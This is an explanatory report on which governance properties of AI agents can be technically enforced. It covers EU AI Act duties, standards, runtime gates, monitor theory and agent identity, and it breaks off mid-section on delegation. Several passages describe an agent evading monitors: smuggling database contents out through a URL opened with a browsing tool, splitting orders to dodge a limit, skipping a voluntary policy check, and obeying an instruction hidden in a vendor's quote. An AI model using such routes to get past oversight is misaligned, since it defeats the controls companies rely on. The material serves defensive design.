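# Which Governance Properties of AI Agents Can Be Technically Implemented

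## What regulators require of AI agents

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with people approving few or none of the steps. Companies use agents to answer customers and issue refunds, rank job applicants, write and deploy software, and process invoices. Because an agent's mistake can take effect before anyone sees it, laws, standards and policy frameworks require agent systems to have certain qualities, called governance properties. An auditor should be able to reconstruct what happened, an affected person should get an explanation, people should be able to intervene, and someone should be accountable for the result. Engineers can guarantee some governance properties. They can only measure others or make them more likely, and nobody has a working method for a few.

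### How an agent works

An agent has four parts. The language model only takes in text and produces text. The tools are ordinary programs that reach something outside the model, such as a search engine, an email account or a payment system. The memory holds what the agent has done so far on the task, and sometimes notes from earlier tasks. The loop, also an ordinary program, links the other three. It sends the model the task, a list of the available tools and the history. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to act on something outside the model. The loop runs the call, adds the result to the history and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the loop reaches a limit on steps or cost.

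The model never acts on the outside world directly, because another program has to run every call and can block it. Much of what engineers can guarantee about agents depends on this.

Definitions of an AI agent differ on borderline cases. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five traits: planning, using external tools, carrying out intermediate steps without approval for each, changing things outside the system, and adjusting the plan in light of results. It treats tool use as the trait that separates an agent from a language model on its own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes drones, vehicles and robots. Most agents in commercial use, however, are language models that call tools.

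As a running example, suppose a manufacturer buys a procurement agent from a software company, which built it on a third company's language model. An employee tells the agent that the plant needs 400 pressure valves by March. The agent searches the web and a supplier database for vendors, emails several for quotes, compares the replies on price, delivery and warranty, and drafts a purchase order in the manufacturer's ordering system. It then asks a manager for approval, and the order should go out only after the manager approves it. The agent's memory holds notes on vendors that delivered late last year.

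An agent's execution path is the ordered sequence of steps it takes on one task, with the inputs and outputs of each. Nobody can write down this agent's path in advance, because each step depends on the last result, and the results come from outside the agent. One vendor has stopped making the valve, another quotes in dollars, and a third has a web page containing text that reads like an instruction to the agent. There are also too many possible paths to list. With five tools and twenty steps, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible orders of tool calls, before counting the free text in each call.

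An ordinary program can also have an enormous number of paths, but a reviewer can read the rule a programmer wrote for each branch. In an agent, the rule for choosing the next step is in the model's weights, billions of numbers that no reviewer can read in that way. The model's word choice is also usually partly random, so the same request can take a different path each time. Tests before release therefore cover only a sample of paths. Assurance about all of them requires checking each tool call as the agent makes it, or restricting what any call can do.

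### When the EU AI Act treats an agent as high-risk

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets detailed, binding rules for most of these properties. It has no legal category of "agent". Nannini and colleagues consider this a deliberate choice, since the legislature wanted a definition of "AI system" that would survive changes in technology, and they show that an agent meets every element of that definition. The Act also distinguishes the language model from the agent that a company builds on it. It sets different duties for the model's developer, the agent's provider (the party that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, in the example the software company), and the deployer (the party that uses it under its own authority, the manufacturer).

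The heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent can be high-risk if it is a product that needs outside assessment under EU product-safety law, such as a toy or a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk if it is used in one of the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. An agent that screens job applicants is therefore high-risk, while one that answers questions about deliveries ordinarily is not.

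Nannini and colleagues note that the EU's AI Office had published nothing specific to agents by early 2026. Draft Commission guidelines on classification have since filled part of the gap. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the drafts say that the provider's intended purpose determines whether a system is high-risk, and that having a human in the process does not exempt it. They also treat linked systems that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as a single system, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting an agent into parts that seem harmless on their own.

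The Act lets a provider declare an Annex III system not high-risk if, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, reports that this exception is narrow under the drafts, because an agentic system has to qualify as a whole and a system that profiles people never qualifies. A provider also cannot rely on a blanket clause in its terms of service forbidding high-risk uses if its marketing and documentation make those uses feasible and foreseeable.

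By these tests the procurement agent is not high-risk, because nothing in Annex III covers buying valves from companies. But Annex III does cover the creditworthiness of individuals and access to self-employment, so a provider that marketed the same agent, with no change to its code, for vetting sole traders' credit or choosing among freelancers might well face the full set of duties. The manager's approval would not change that. The agent is already subject to one lighter duty because it exchanges emails with salespeople. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

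### What the Act demands of high-risk systems

Even where they do not bind, the high-risk duties are a useful yardstick, because they put into legal wording what other frameworks only describe.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over its lifetime, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the Act's three purposes for these logs. They should help to identify situations where the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification" (roughly, an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its purpose), support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. The Act does not specify which data to record, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide points out. The provider has to decide,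 for example, whether a procurement agent's log should hold the full text of every quote or only the fact that a quote arrived.

Article 13, on transparency towards the deployer, requires the provider to build the system so that the deployer can interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures.

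Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output), interpret the output, and decide to disregard, override or reverse it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must also be able to interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". Software that scores loan applications can be halted safely at almost any point, but an agent that stops after emailing an acceptance to a vendor and before entering the order in the company's books leaves behind a commitment that nobody has recorded.

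Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. According to the German engineering association VDE, they must follow the instructions for use, carry out the oversight measures and suspend use if risks or malfunctions appear. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system (critical infrastructure excepted), the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not require an account of the model's inner workings,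 and it leaves open how closely the explanation must match the process that produced the output.

### New dates and missing standards

The high-risk requirements on logging, transparency and oversight do not apply yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028.

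The European Parliament adopted its position on this amendment on 16 June 2026, and the Council made its decision on 29 June (European Parliament, 2026; Council of the EU, 2026). The regulation is dated 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated on 21 October 2026, gives 29 May as the adoption date. That date is before both decisions, so it cannot be right and is probably a month too early.

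The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list the late preparation of standards among the reasons for the delay. The Act states goals, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. Using them is voluntary, but once a standard is listed in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume its system meets the corresponding legal requirement. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025.

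One standard, EN 18286, is finished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its listing in the Official Journal, which gives it legal effect, to 14 October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its own work. The standards on logging and human oversight, which an engineer needs to know what an agent should log or what its stop button has to do, are still drafts.

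The logging draft went out for public comment on 28 May 2026, about fifteen months behind schedule. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for *prEN 18229-1* lists 30 May 2027 as the expected publication date, about six months before the Annex III duties begin. The draft makes Article 12 more specific. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning from automatic logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Where a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must set a log retention period long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its source.

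The draft on human oversight is at a similar stage. DIN, the German standards institute, published it in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The draft has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on the transition to a safe state. Another clause covers cases where human intervention in real time is technically infeasible, which could easily include an agent that makes tool calls faster than a person can read them.

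The situation seems not to have changed by the start of December. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was still pressing the Commission over how the standards bodies do this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). That could change quickly, though, because an exceptional procedure for the most delayed drafts lets the standards bodies skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well. In that case, they will address the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), so a first edition may appear with known objections unresolved.

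The Commission had proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of the standards. The legislators dropped that link, as Paul, Weiss notes, so the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready.

### Singapore and the United States

Singapore addresses AI agents more specifically than the EU does, but makes less compulsory. It released its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026 and has since updated it. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found no other formal framework devoted to agentic AI when it was written. According to the framework, there is no consensus on what an agent is, but agents commonly plan and act with some independence over several steps towards a user's goal.

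The framework has four dimensions. The first is to assess and bound the risks before deployment, by choosing suitable tasks and limiting the tools and data the agent can access. For the procurement agent, this might mean read-only access to the supplier database and no access to payments. The second is to make people meaningfully accountable. The company names who is responsible, decides when a person must approve the agent's actions, and guards against people approving by reflex. The third is technical controls and processes, from testing before release to monitoring afterwards. The fourth is end-user responsibility, which means telling employees what the agent can do and training them to work with it. Companies are not legally required to follow the framework, but general law still applies to whatever their agents do.

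In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative imposes no duties on anyone, since NIST writes standards and guidance and does not regulate. It supports industry-led standards for agents, open protocols that let agents work with one another and with other software, and research on agent security and identity. This research has already produced a paper on how to identify agents and authorise their actions.

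Of these texts, only the AI Act and its amendment bind companies directly. The Commission will explain in its guidelines how it interprets the Act, but the courts have final authority over its meaning. A voluntary text, such as Singapore's framework or a NIST standard, can still become binding if the manufacturer writes it into its contract with the software company.

### From a requirement to a grade

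Judging whether an agent complies requires distinguishing four easily confused concepts. A requirement is an obligation set out in a text, such as automatic logging under Article 12. A property is the quality the requirement is meant to secure, in this case auditability. A mechanism is engineering meant to provide that property, such as a program that copies every tool call, with its time, inputs and any approval, into a store the agent cannot edit. Evidence lets someone else check that the mechanism worked, and here it consists of the stored entries and a test showing that an alteration would be detected.

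Any of the four can be present without the others. A log that records that an email was sent, but not what it said, may count as automatic recording, yet an auditor couldn't use it to tell what the agent promised the vendor. Similarly, "full audit logging" in a product brochure describes a mechanism, and the buyer still has to find out whether that mechanism provides the property.

How firmly a mechanism delivers its property is a matter of three grades.

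A property is enforced when a mechanism outside the model blocks every violation or otherwise guarantees the property. Suppose the manufacturer allows no order above €10,000 without a director's signature. A small program between the agent and the ordering system checks each purchase order and rejects any that breaks the rule. Checking each proposed action before it takes effect is called runtime enforcement. This check works the same way whatever the model outputs, even if someone has tricked it. The guarantee depends on complete mediation, meaning that no action can reach the outside world without passing the check. If the agent also has a password for a vendor's online shop, it could bypass the check by ordering there. The guarantee also covers only the rule as written, so the agent could place two €9,000 orders without a signature.

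A property is estimated when a mechanism only measures or lowers the rate of failure. For example, a dishonest vendor can hide an instruction in its price quote to make the agent rank that vendor first. Engineers can build a filter for such instructions and count how many it catches in a test. But the count covers only the attacks in the test, and the filter may miss an instruction that is worded differently.

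A property is unimplemented when no known mechanism establishes it. If the agent recommends one vendor and writes that its warranty terms were the best, the manager can check whether they were. But no known method can establish that the warranty led the model to its choice, rather than the order in which the quotes arrived.

Each grade applies to a specific claim, and a single governance property usually contains several claims. For example, human oversight of the procurement agent includes the claim that no order leaves without a manager's approval, which the same kind of program that checks the amount can enforce. It also includes the claim that the manager reads the order properly before approving it, which can at best be estimated.

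## Which rules a machine can enforce

A small program can enforce the manufacturer's €10,000 limit on unsigned orders, but not the equally clear rule that every vendor who sends a quote eventually gets a reply. The two rules differ in logical form, and computer scientists worked out this difference for ordinary software long before anyone built agents on language models.

### Stopping a run before it breaks a rule

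Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program as it runs and stop it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating system access checks work this way. The monitor has information about the program's past steps and its next one, but not about later steps or what the program would have done with other inputs.

A rule must meet three conditions for such a monitor to enforce it. First, whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, because the monitor only ever follows one run. Second, if a partial run breaks the rule, later steps must not be able to repair the violation, because the run could end before they happen. Third, every run that breaks the rule must do so after some finite number of steps, or the monitor would never reach a point at which to act.

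A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, a technical term for a requirement that some specified bad thing, dangerous or not, never happens. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, such as the reply to the vendor. An agent that has taken thirty steps without replying may still reply at step 31, and the same is true after three hundred steps, so the monitor never has grounds for stopping it. Stopping it would also ensure that the reply never comes.

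Schneider's simplest example of an enforceable rule forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and in the second it blocks any attempt to send. A monitor cannot force an action, however. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can keep the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, a monitor can block all of the procurement agent's other tool calls until the agent enters a confirmed order in the company's books, but it cannot make the agent enter the order.

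Adding a deadline turns "eventually" into a safety property, because if a vendor has no reply after 24 hours, the rule has definitely been broken. But a monitor still cannot enforce the deadline, because time keeps passing after it stops the agent. If the limit is fifty steps instead of 24 hours, the monitor can enforce it by halting the agent before the fiftieth step. Halting the agent keeps the rule from being broken, but the vendor still gets no reply.

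A guarantee of safety doesn't guarantee that the agent does anything useful. Schneider points out that forbidding more than an enforceable rule requires never breaks the rule, so even a monitor that forbids everything enforces it. For the same reason, two monitors in a row enforce both of their rules, so a company can add rules one at a time without weakening the earlier ones.

The theory needs little change to apply to agents. *VIGIL* (2026) uses it for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. It translates each rule about a whole run into a logical formula about the recorded steps, and an automatic solver checks whether the run complies.

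### Holding back and inserting actions

Stopping the program is the crudest response to a violation. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker also let the monitor suppress and insert actions, and called the result an edit automaton. The program runs as if its actions had gone through while the monitor holds them back. When the held sequence becomes valid, the monitor releases all of it at once, much as a database handles a transaction.

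Such a monitor can enforce every safety property and some liveness properties. For example, it can enforce the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit, by holding back the program's actions until the audit takes place. In general, the method works for rules under which an endless run is valid exactly when it passes through infinitely many points where the run so far is valid, because at each of those points the monitor can release the actions it has held.

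For the procurement agent, a monitor could hold each purchase order until the agent has written the matching entry in the books, and then release both. This works because the order can wait. The monitor could not hold the request for a quote in the same way, because the agent needs the vendor's answer before it can continue. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a monitor cannot get the response to an email without actually sending it.

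In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves a corresponding result for gates on AI agents. A gate is a program that enforces rules at runtime on an agent's tool calls, whose effects may be irreversible. A gate that must stop every violation and leave every compliant run untouched can enforce exactly the safety properties that it has enough memory to track. Ray's example of a rule that such a gate cannot enforce is that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. The gate cannot retract a payment once it has gone out, and blocking the payment may interfere with a run in which the confirmation would have come.

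Many real duties have this form. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that may install software but must then notify the chief information security officer. They argue that widely used rule languages cannot natively express such a duty because they only allow or deny actions. Their prototype permits the installation, attaches the duty to the tool's result for the agent to act on, and registers a deadline. The system does not prevent the agent from missing the deadline, but it detects the failure and escalates it.

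A company can often do better by rewriting the duty. It can require the notice before the installation, which makes the rule a safety property, or have the enforcement program send the notice. Both options work for a standard notice that a simple program can check or write, but not for a duty such as giving a vendor a considered answer to a question about warranty terms.

### Rules that compare runs

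Suppose vendor A has quoted €42 per valve in confidence, and the agent then emails vendor B, "Could you do €41?" The email does not mention A. Whether it reveals A's price depends on what the agent would have written if A had quoted €50. If it would have asked B for €49, B can work out A's price from the question, but if it would have asked for €41 anyway, B learns nothing about A's price. No monitor can determine this from the actual run, which does not show what the agent would have written after a different quote.

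*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) provides a theory of rules that apply to all of a system's possible runs taken together. A rule about individual runs corresponds to the set of runs that comply with it. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, and a system is acceptable if the set of all runs it can produce is one of them. The paper's main example is noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with access to secrets not affect what other users observe. Another example is a limit on the mean response time over all runs, which allows a slow run if enough others are fast.

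Blocking more of a program's behaviour can break a hyperproperty, though it can never break a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Restricting the program to output only the secret bit makes it leak the secret every time. Similarly, a gate that blocks some emails could reveal information through which emails it lets through.

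The usual solution is to enforce a stricter safety property that implies the desired property. The manufacturer could forbid the agent to write to any vendor after reading another vendor's quote. That would protect the prices, but it would also prevent ordinary negotiation. A finer method attaches a confidentiality label to each piece of data and copies the label to anywhere the data might have moved. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for agents that run commands on a computer. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the system treats the second file as possibly containing data from the first, even if the two are unrelated. As a result, it sometimes blocks harmless actions.

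Checking several fairness requirements also means comparing runs. For example, a ranking of vendors must not depend on the order in which their quotes arrived. This rule is precise, but a gate that has only one ranking cannot check it. An auditor can rerun the agent with the quotes shuffled and count how often the ranking changes, but this gives only an estimate for the cases the auditor tried.

### Scoring an action against the path so far

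Within a single run, a rule can still take account of much more than the next action. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a general form for such rules. Two of the three work at Kyvvu, a company that develops an engine for enforcing them, and the paper reports no experiments. In their framework, each rule j is a function

π_j(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

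Here A is the agent's identity with its registered details, P is its path so far, s* is the action the agent proposes, and Σ is a record shared across all of the company's agents. The score is meant to be the probability that the action would violate the rule. The function has to be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the score.

The path matters because many violations consist of several steps that are each harmless on their own. A rule that adds up the orders on the path would stop the second of the two €9,000 orders that each fall under the €10,000 limit. If two agents place one order each, Σ has to hold the running total. To avoid rereading the path every time, the engine can keep a few running values, such as the total spent, the most sensitive data read and whether a person has approved the action.

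Access control is the special case in which the function checks only whether the type of action is on the agent's list of permitted actions. It returns 0 if the type is listed and 1 if it is not, regardless of what the agent did before or what the action contains. An agent without permission to send email therefore cannot send any. But if an agent has permission both to read contract prices and to send email, access control cannot stop it from reading the prices and then sending an email.

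A prompt, by contrast, defines no such function. An instruction such as "never email contract prices" may well make the model less likely to propose such an email, but if the model proposes one anyway, nothing compares the email with the instruction or holds it back. Compliance with the instruction is therefore an estimated property.

The engine then combines the scores of all the rules into one:

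v = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j)

The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the rules are multiplied together. Suppose the manufacturer rates the sensitivity of its data from 0 to 5, and the agent has read contract prices with a rating of 3. It is at step 40 of a permitted 200 and proposes to email a vendor. Kaptein and colleagues describe a rule against data leaks that, for any action sending data outside, divides the highest sensitivity so far by the top of the scale. This gives 3/5 = 0.6. Their rule on the length of a run rises in proportion to the number of steps and gives 40/200 = 0.2. The combined score is

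v = 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.2) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68

The company sets thresholds that determine whether the engine allows the action, blocks it, or pauses the run, for instance to ask a person. If the agent had read nothing sensitive, the same email at the same step would score only 0.2.

The result, 0.68, would be a probability only if the individual scores were calibrated, so that about 60% of the actions scoring 0.6 under the leak rule were actual leaks. Nobody has shown this for a scale of data sensitivity. The score for length is even further from a probability, because an agent at step 40 of a permitted 200 cannot break the limit with its next action. Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem. It requires many recorded runs with the real violations marked, and not enough of these exist. Kyvvu's own engine treats its scores as indications of severity.

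Calibrated scores would not be enough either, because multiplying the terms is correct only if the violations are independent. Suppose 0.6 and 0.2 were true probabilities. The chance of at least one violation would be 0.6 if the less likely one occurred only alongside the other, and 0.8 if the two never occurred together. The formula gives 0.68 in both cases. The range grows quickly with more rules. Ten rules that each score 0.1 combine to about 0.65, while the true figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1. Ray finds the same problem with gates that block whenever any of several automated judges raises an alarm. Without knowing how the judges' errors depend on one another, one can only bound how often the gate will fail.

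Independence and calibration don't matter for rules that return only 0 or 1. With such rules, v is 1 when at least one rule forbids the action and 0 when none does, so the formula amounts to "block if any rule is broken". According to Kaptein and colleagues, most rules that organisations need are of this type. A company can therefore enforce a spending limit and treat a graduated leak score as a reason for a closer look, but combining the two into a single number makes that distinction less clear.

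### What Rice's theorem rules out

McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, makes a much more sweeping claim, that judging the behaviour of AI systems can never fully control their effects on the world. McCann works at the company Mashin and argues for an architecture that he has implemented. The argument has four premises:

1. Agents run programs in general-purpose languages such as Python. These languages are Turing-complete, meaning that they can express any computation a computer can carry out.
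2. Whether a program complies with a policy depends only on what it does. If two programs produce the same outputs and effects for every input, either both comply or neither does.
3. The policy is not trivial, so some programs comply and others do not.
4. By a theorem that Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can correctly decide a non-trivial property of this kind for every program.

It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its effects comply with the policy.

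The reason is the halting problem. If a program only computes, and someone adds a final line that emails the supplier database to a stranger, the new program leaks the database if and only if the original program finishes. A perfect leak detector could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

The argument correctly rules out a scanner that can always tell whether any script an agent might write could leak data. It does not rule out a scanner that rejects every script it cannot clear, including some good ones. It also does not rule out requiring a proof with each program. Schneider describes this approach, called proof-carrying code, in which the receiving computer only has to check the proof.

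A gate inspects one declared action, whereas the theorem concerns arbitrary programs over all possible inputs. When the agent proposes an order for €12,000 to vendor 318, the gate compares the amount with a limit and looks up the vendor in a list. Both checks always finish. The gate does not need to predict what the model will do next, because the next action must also pass the gate. If the program behind the agent runs forever without proposing anything, no order goes out.

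McCann's solution relies on the same point. In his architecture, programs can only compute and submit structured descriptions of the effects they request, and a single boundary carries out or refuses each effect. The boundary checks the description, which is finite data, so Rice's theorem does not apply. The theorem is therefore a good reason to place the check at the tool call.

McCann also applies the theorem to content filters, but it is less relevant to them than he suggests because, as he acknowledges, a filter examines one finite message at a time. Filtering is difficult because nobody has a formal definition of "harmful" or "misleading" for a filter to apply.

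This difficulty also affects gates. Suppose the agent writes to vendor B, "We have a lower offer from another supplier", and the lower offer does not include delivery. B is an approved recipient, the email contains no confidential figure, and its claim is true. It may still mislead B into cutting a price that was already the better one. Whether it does depends on what B knows and will infer, which the tool call does not contain. The gate can use a second language model to judge whether the email is misleading, but the result is then an estimate.

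Ray's theorem likewise assumes correct answers to the yes-or-no questions in a rule. A program can reliably determine whether a recipient has received more than the daily limit, but determining whether an email contains personal data requires a fallible judge. One can set the judge's threshold so that it misses no more than a chosen share of violations on average, provided that future violations resemble those used to set the threshold. But the resulting gate may block everything, as happened with all 23 judges in Ray's test when that share was set at 5%.

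Undecidability does return when analyzing the rules themselves. A company may want to know whether a new rule can ever take effect. Ray proves that no algorithm can always answer this if the rule language includes two counters that can go both up and down and that rules can test for zero. The question becomes decidable if counters can only go up and the language meets some further restrictions. This restricted language can still express spending caps and a ban on sending after a user withdraws access. With either language, the gate can decide each action, but with the first, the author of the rules may be unable to find out whether a rule can ever take effect.

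### Sorting the requirements of a procurement agent

Laws and standards are rarely written as yes-or-no questions about a tool call. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers a method for deciding which requirements belong at a gate. It starts by rewriting each requirement as seven items: who acts, what kind of action it is, what it affects, under which condition, what decisions the control can return, what evidence it records and who is responsible for it. For example, "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" becomes a check that the vendor is on the approved list, run when the agent creates an order for a vendor record. The check allows or denies the order and leaves a signed record, and the procurement department is responsible for it. A requirement that nobody can rewrite this way is probably not ready for a gate.

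Koch then applies six criteria. A requirement suits runtime enforcement if:

- the harm has to be prevented before the action, because a later review would come too late;
- a machine can observe the necessary facts before the action;
- someone can write the rule in crisp terms;
- applying it takes little social or ethical judgment;
- a mistake would be hard to undo;
- the control leaves clear evidence of what it did.

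The criteria mix two questions: whether a machine can enforce a requirement, and whether enforcing it is worthwhile. The first depends on having observable facts, a precise rule and little need for judgment, and the second on the timing and reversibility of the harm. Koch calls the criteria heuristic and has not tested them on a real deployment, but they work well on his example of a procurement agent.

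| Requirement | Koch's rating | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive purchase orders | High | Check of the vendor's identifier before the agent creates the order |
| A person approves purchases above €5,000 | High | Approval gate on the amount |
| The agent accesses only the systems it needs for procurement | High to medium | Narrow credentials and a check on each tool call |
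| Every action that changes something is attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Recording during the run, replay and review afterwards |
| Supplier ranking is fair, explainable and contestable | Low | Design of the ranking, audits and human review |

The approved-vendor rule meets all six criteria. The proposed order contains the vendor's identifier, the list exists beforehand, looking up the identifier takes no judgment, and an order is hard to take back once it has reached a vendor. But the gate checks only that the identifier is on the list. If someone has changed the bank details in that vendor's record, the order still passes and the money goes to the wrong account. The approval threshold is equally clear-cut.

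The access requirement depends on which systems the agent "needs", and someone has to judge that. A gate can then enforce the decision, but it can't check whether the decision was right. McCann concedes that his own architecture, even if it enforces its policy perfectly, will enforce a bad policy just as well.

For attribution and replay, a program can refuse to carry out an action until it has written a record of it, which is a safety property. Whether someone can later reconstruct the run depends on what the records contain.

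The ranking requirement fails nearly every criterion. Nobody has a precise rule for fairness between suppliers, people disagree about it for good reasons, and an unfair pattern may only show over many rankings. Even if fairness were defined precisely, for example as a vendor's rank not depending on its nationality, a gate could not enforce that rule, because checking it requires comparing runs. A gate could still enforce parts of the requirement, such as by holding every order until the agent has filed a written explanation and the losing vendors have had five days to object. That would make the ranking easier to contest, but it would not show that the ranking was fair or that the explanation was true.

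### When an action bypasses the gate

Every guarantee in this section depends on complete mediation, which means that no action can bypass the monitor. Schneider explicitly assumes this, along with isolation, which means that the program cannot alter the monitor's rules or memory. He also warns that a rule against sending messages blocks only the methods of sending on its list, and some methods may lie deep inside the system.

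An agent can send data out of a company by opening a web page. McCann describes an agent with a filter on its outgoing email. The agent queries a database, encodes the result in a web address and opens the address with its browsing tool, which sends the data out as part of the request. The filter doesn't stop this because it checks only email. McCann calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the routes to the outside, an agent has a 63% chance of taking at least one unchecked action in 100, and is nearly certain to take one in 1,000. This calculation unrealistically treats each action as an independent random draw. The risk is lower for an agent whose task never involves the uncovered routes, and can be higher for one following an attacker's instructions, because it may go straight to an uncovered route.

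A gate also does nothing if the agent never consults it. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the policy engine but could skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action can proceed without it. Only enforced compliance supports a guarantee. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026), written by two employees of the vendor Aurite AI, adds that a company's staff can create agents the company does not know about. An agent that never goes through the gate bypasses the identity check, the policy and the log. The remedy is to put the check at a point every action must pass through. For example, if only the gate holds the password to the ordering system, an unknown agent can request an order but cannot place it.

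Oswal and Cadeddu's gate also refuses any action that no rule permits, including actions that nobody foresaw. It records each refusal, and an operator can later decide whether to write a rule for that kind of action.

Complete mediation is hardest to achieve when agents execute code. When an agent calls a tool to run a script, the gate receives a single action. The script may then read a hundred files, open network connections and start other programs, and none of these steps appears as a tool call. Predicting what the script will do from its text means analyzing an arbitrary program, so Rice's theorem applies after all. Kaptein and colleagues list this among their open problems and describe interception as "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant".

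The alternative is to check what the script does instead of what it looks like. Sistla and colleagues built a system that runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the real files and records its requests to the operating system. It makes the changes permanent only if the rules allow everything the command did. This is Ligatti and colleagues' method of holding actions back until they prove acceptable. It suits file changes because nobody outside can see them until they are made permanent. Network requests are harder to hold back because a script often needs the answer before it can continue. The system holds each request at a proxy, a program that relays traffic, and must release or drop it based on what the script has done so far.

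Complete mediation then depends on the operating system, the tracing program and the proxy, and on correctly translating low-level requests into actions that the rules cover. The system can block access to outside databases and background programs, but it cannot follow data through them in detail. It also cannot stop a script from writing a misleading report to a permitted file. The procurement agent can avoid most of these problems because it can compare quotes and draft orders without a tool that runs code.

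## Identity: knowing which agent acted and for whom

A gate that limits the procurement agent's spending must identify which agent is making the request and whose money it is spending. The manufacturer can look this up on its own network, but a vendor who receives an order over the internet has only the information sent with it.

Identification picks out one agent among others, usually by a unique name or number. Authentication tests whether the party using that name is entitled to it, usually by checking that it holds a secret key. Authorisation determines which actions that party may take. In delegation, a principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) passes some of its own authority to the agent. Together, these let the vendor establish which agent sent this order, whether it really came from that agent, whether the agent may place such an order, and who gave it permission.

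Many agents carry an API key, a fixed string that gives them access to an online service. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, points out that such a key doesn't prove an agent's identity, because any person or program that gets hold of it can use it.

### Why an agent fits neither kind of account

Companies have long had user accounts for people and service accounts for programs. A user account lasts as long as the person's job. A service account belongs to a program that may run for months, and a reviewer can read the program's code to find out what it might request. An agent may exist for a single task, and its model chooses the requests as it goes. An agent can also create other agents, for instance one to negotiate with each vendor. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that if a person has to register each agent, employees will either wait for registration before every task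 or skip it.

Their own system uses workload identity, a method developed for ordinary cloud software. The platform observes which program is running, where, and under which service account, and uses this information to issue a credential that expires within minutes. This suits short-lived agents, but it establishes only which program is running, not whether that program may pay a certain vendor €4,000, which is a separate decision.

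### From the employee to the agent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an outsider to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person gave it the necessary permissions. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a user give one online service access to another, and OpenID Connect, which adds user login to OAuth. Both use tokens, small pieces of data that an issuer can sign digitally to make any later change detectable.

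Suppose an employee wants the procurement agent to order a first batch of valves for up to €5,000. Delegation then takes five steps:

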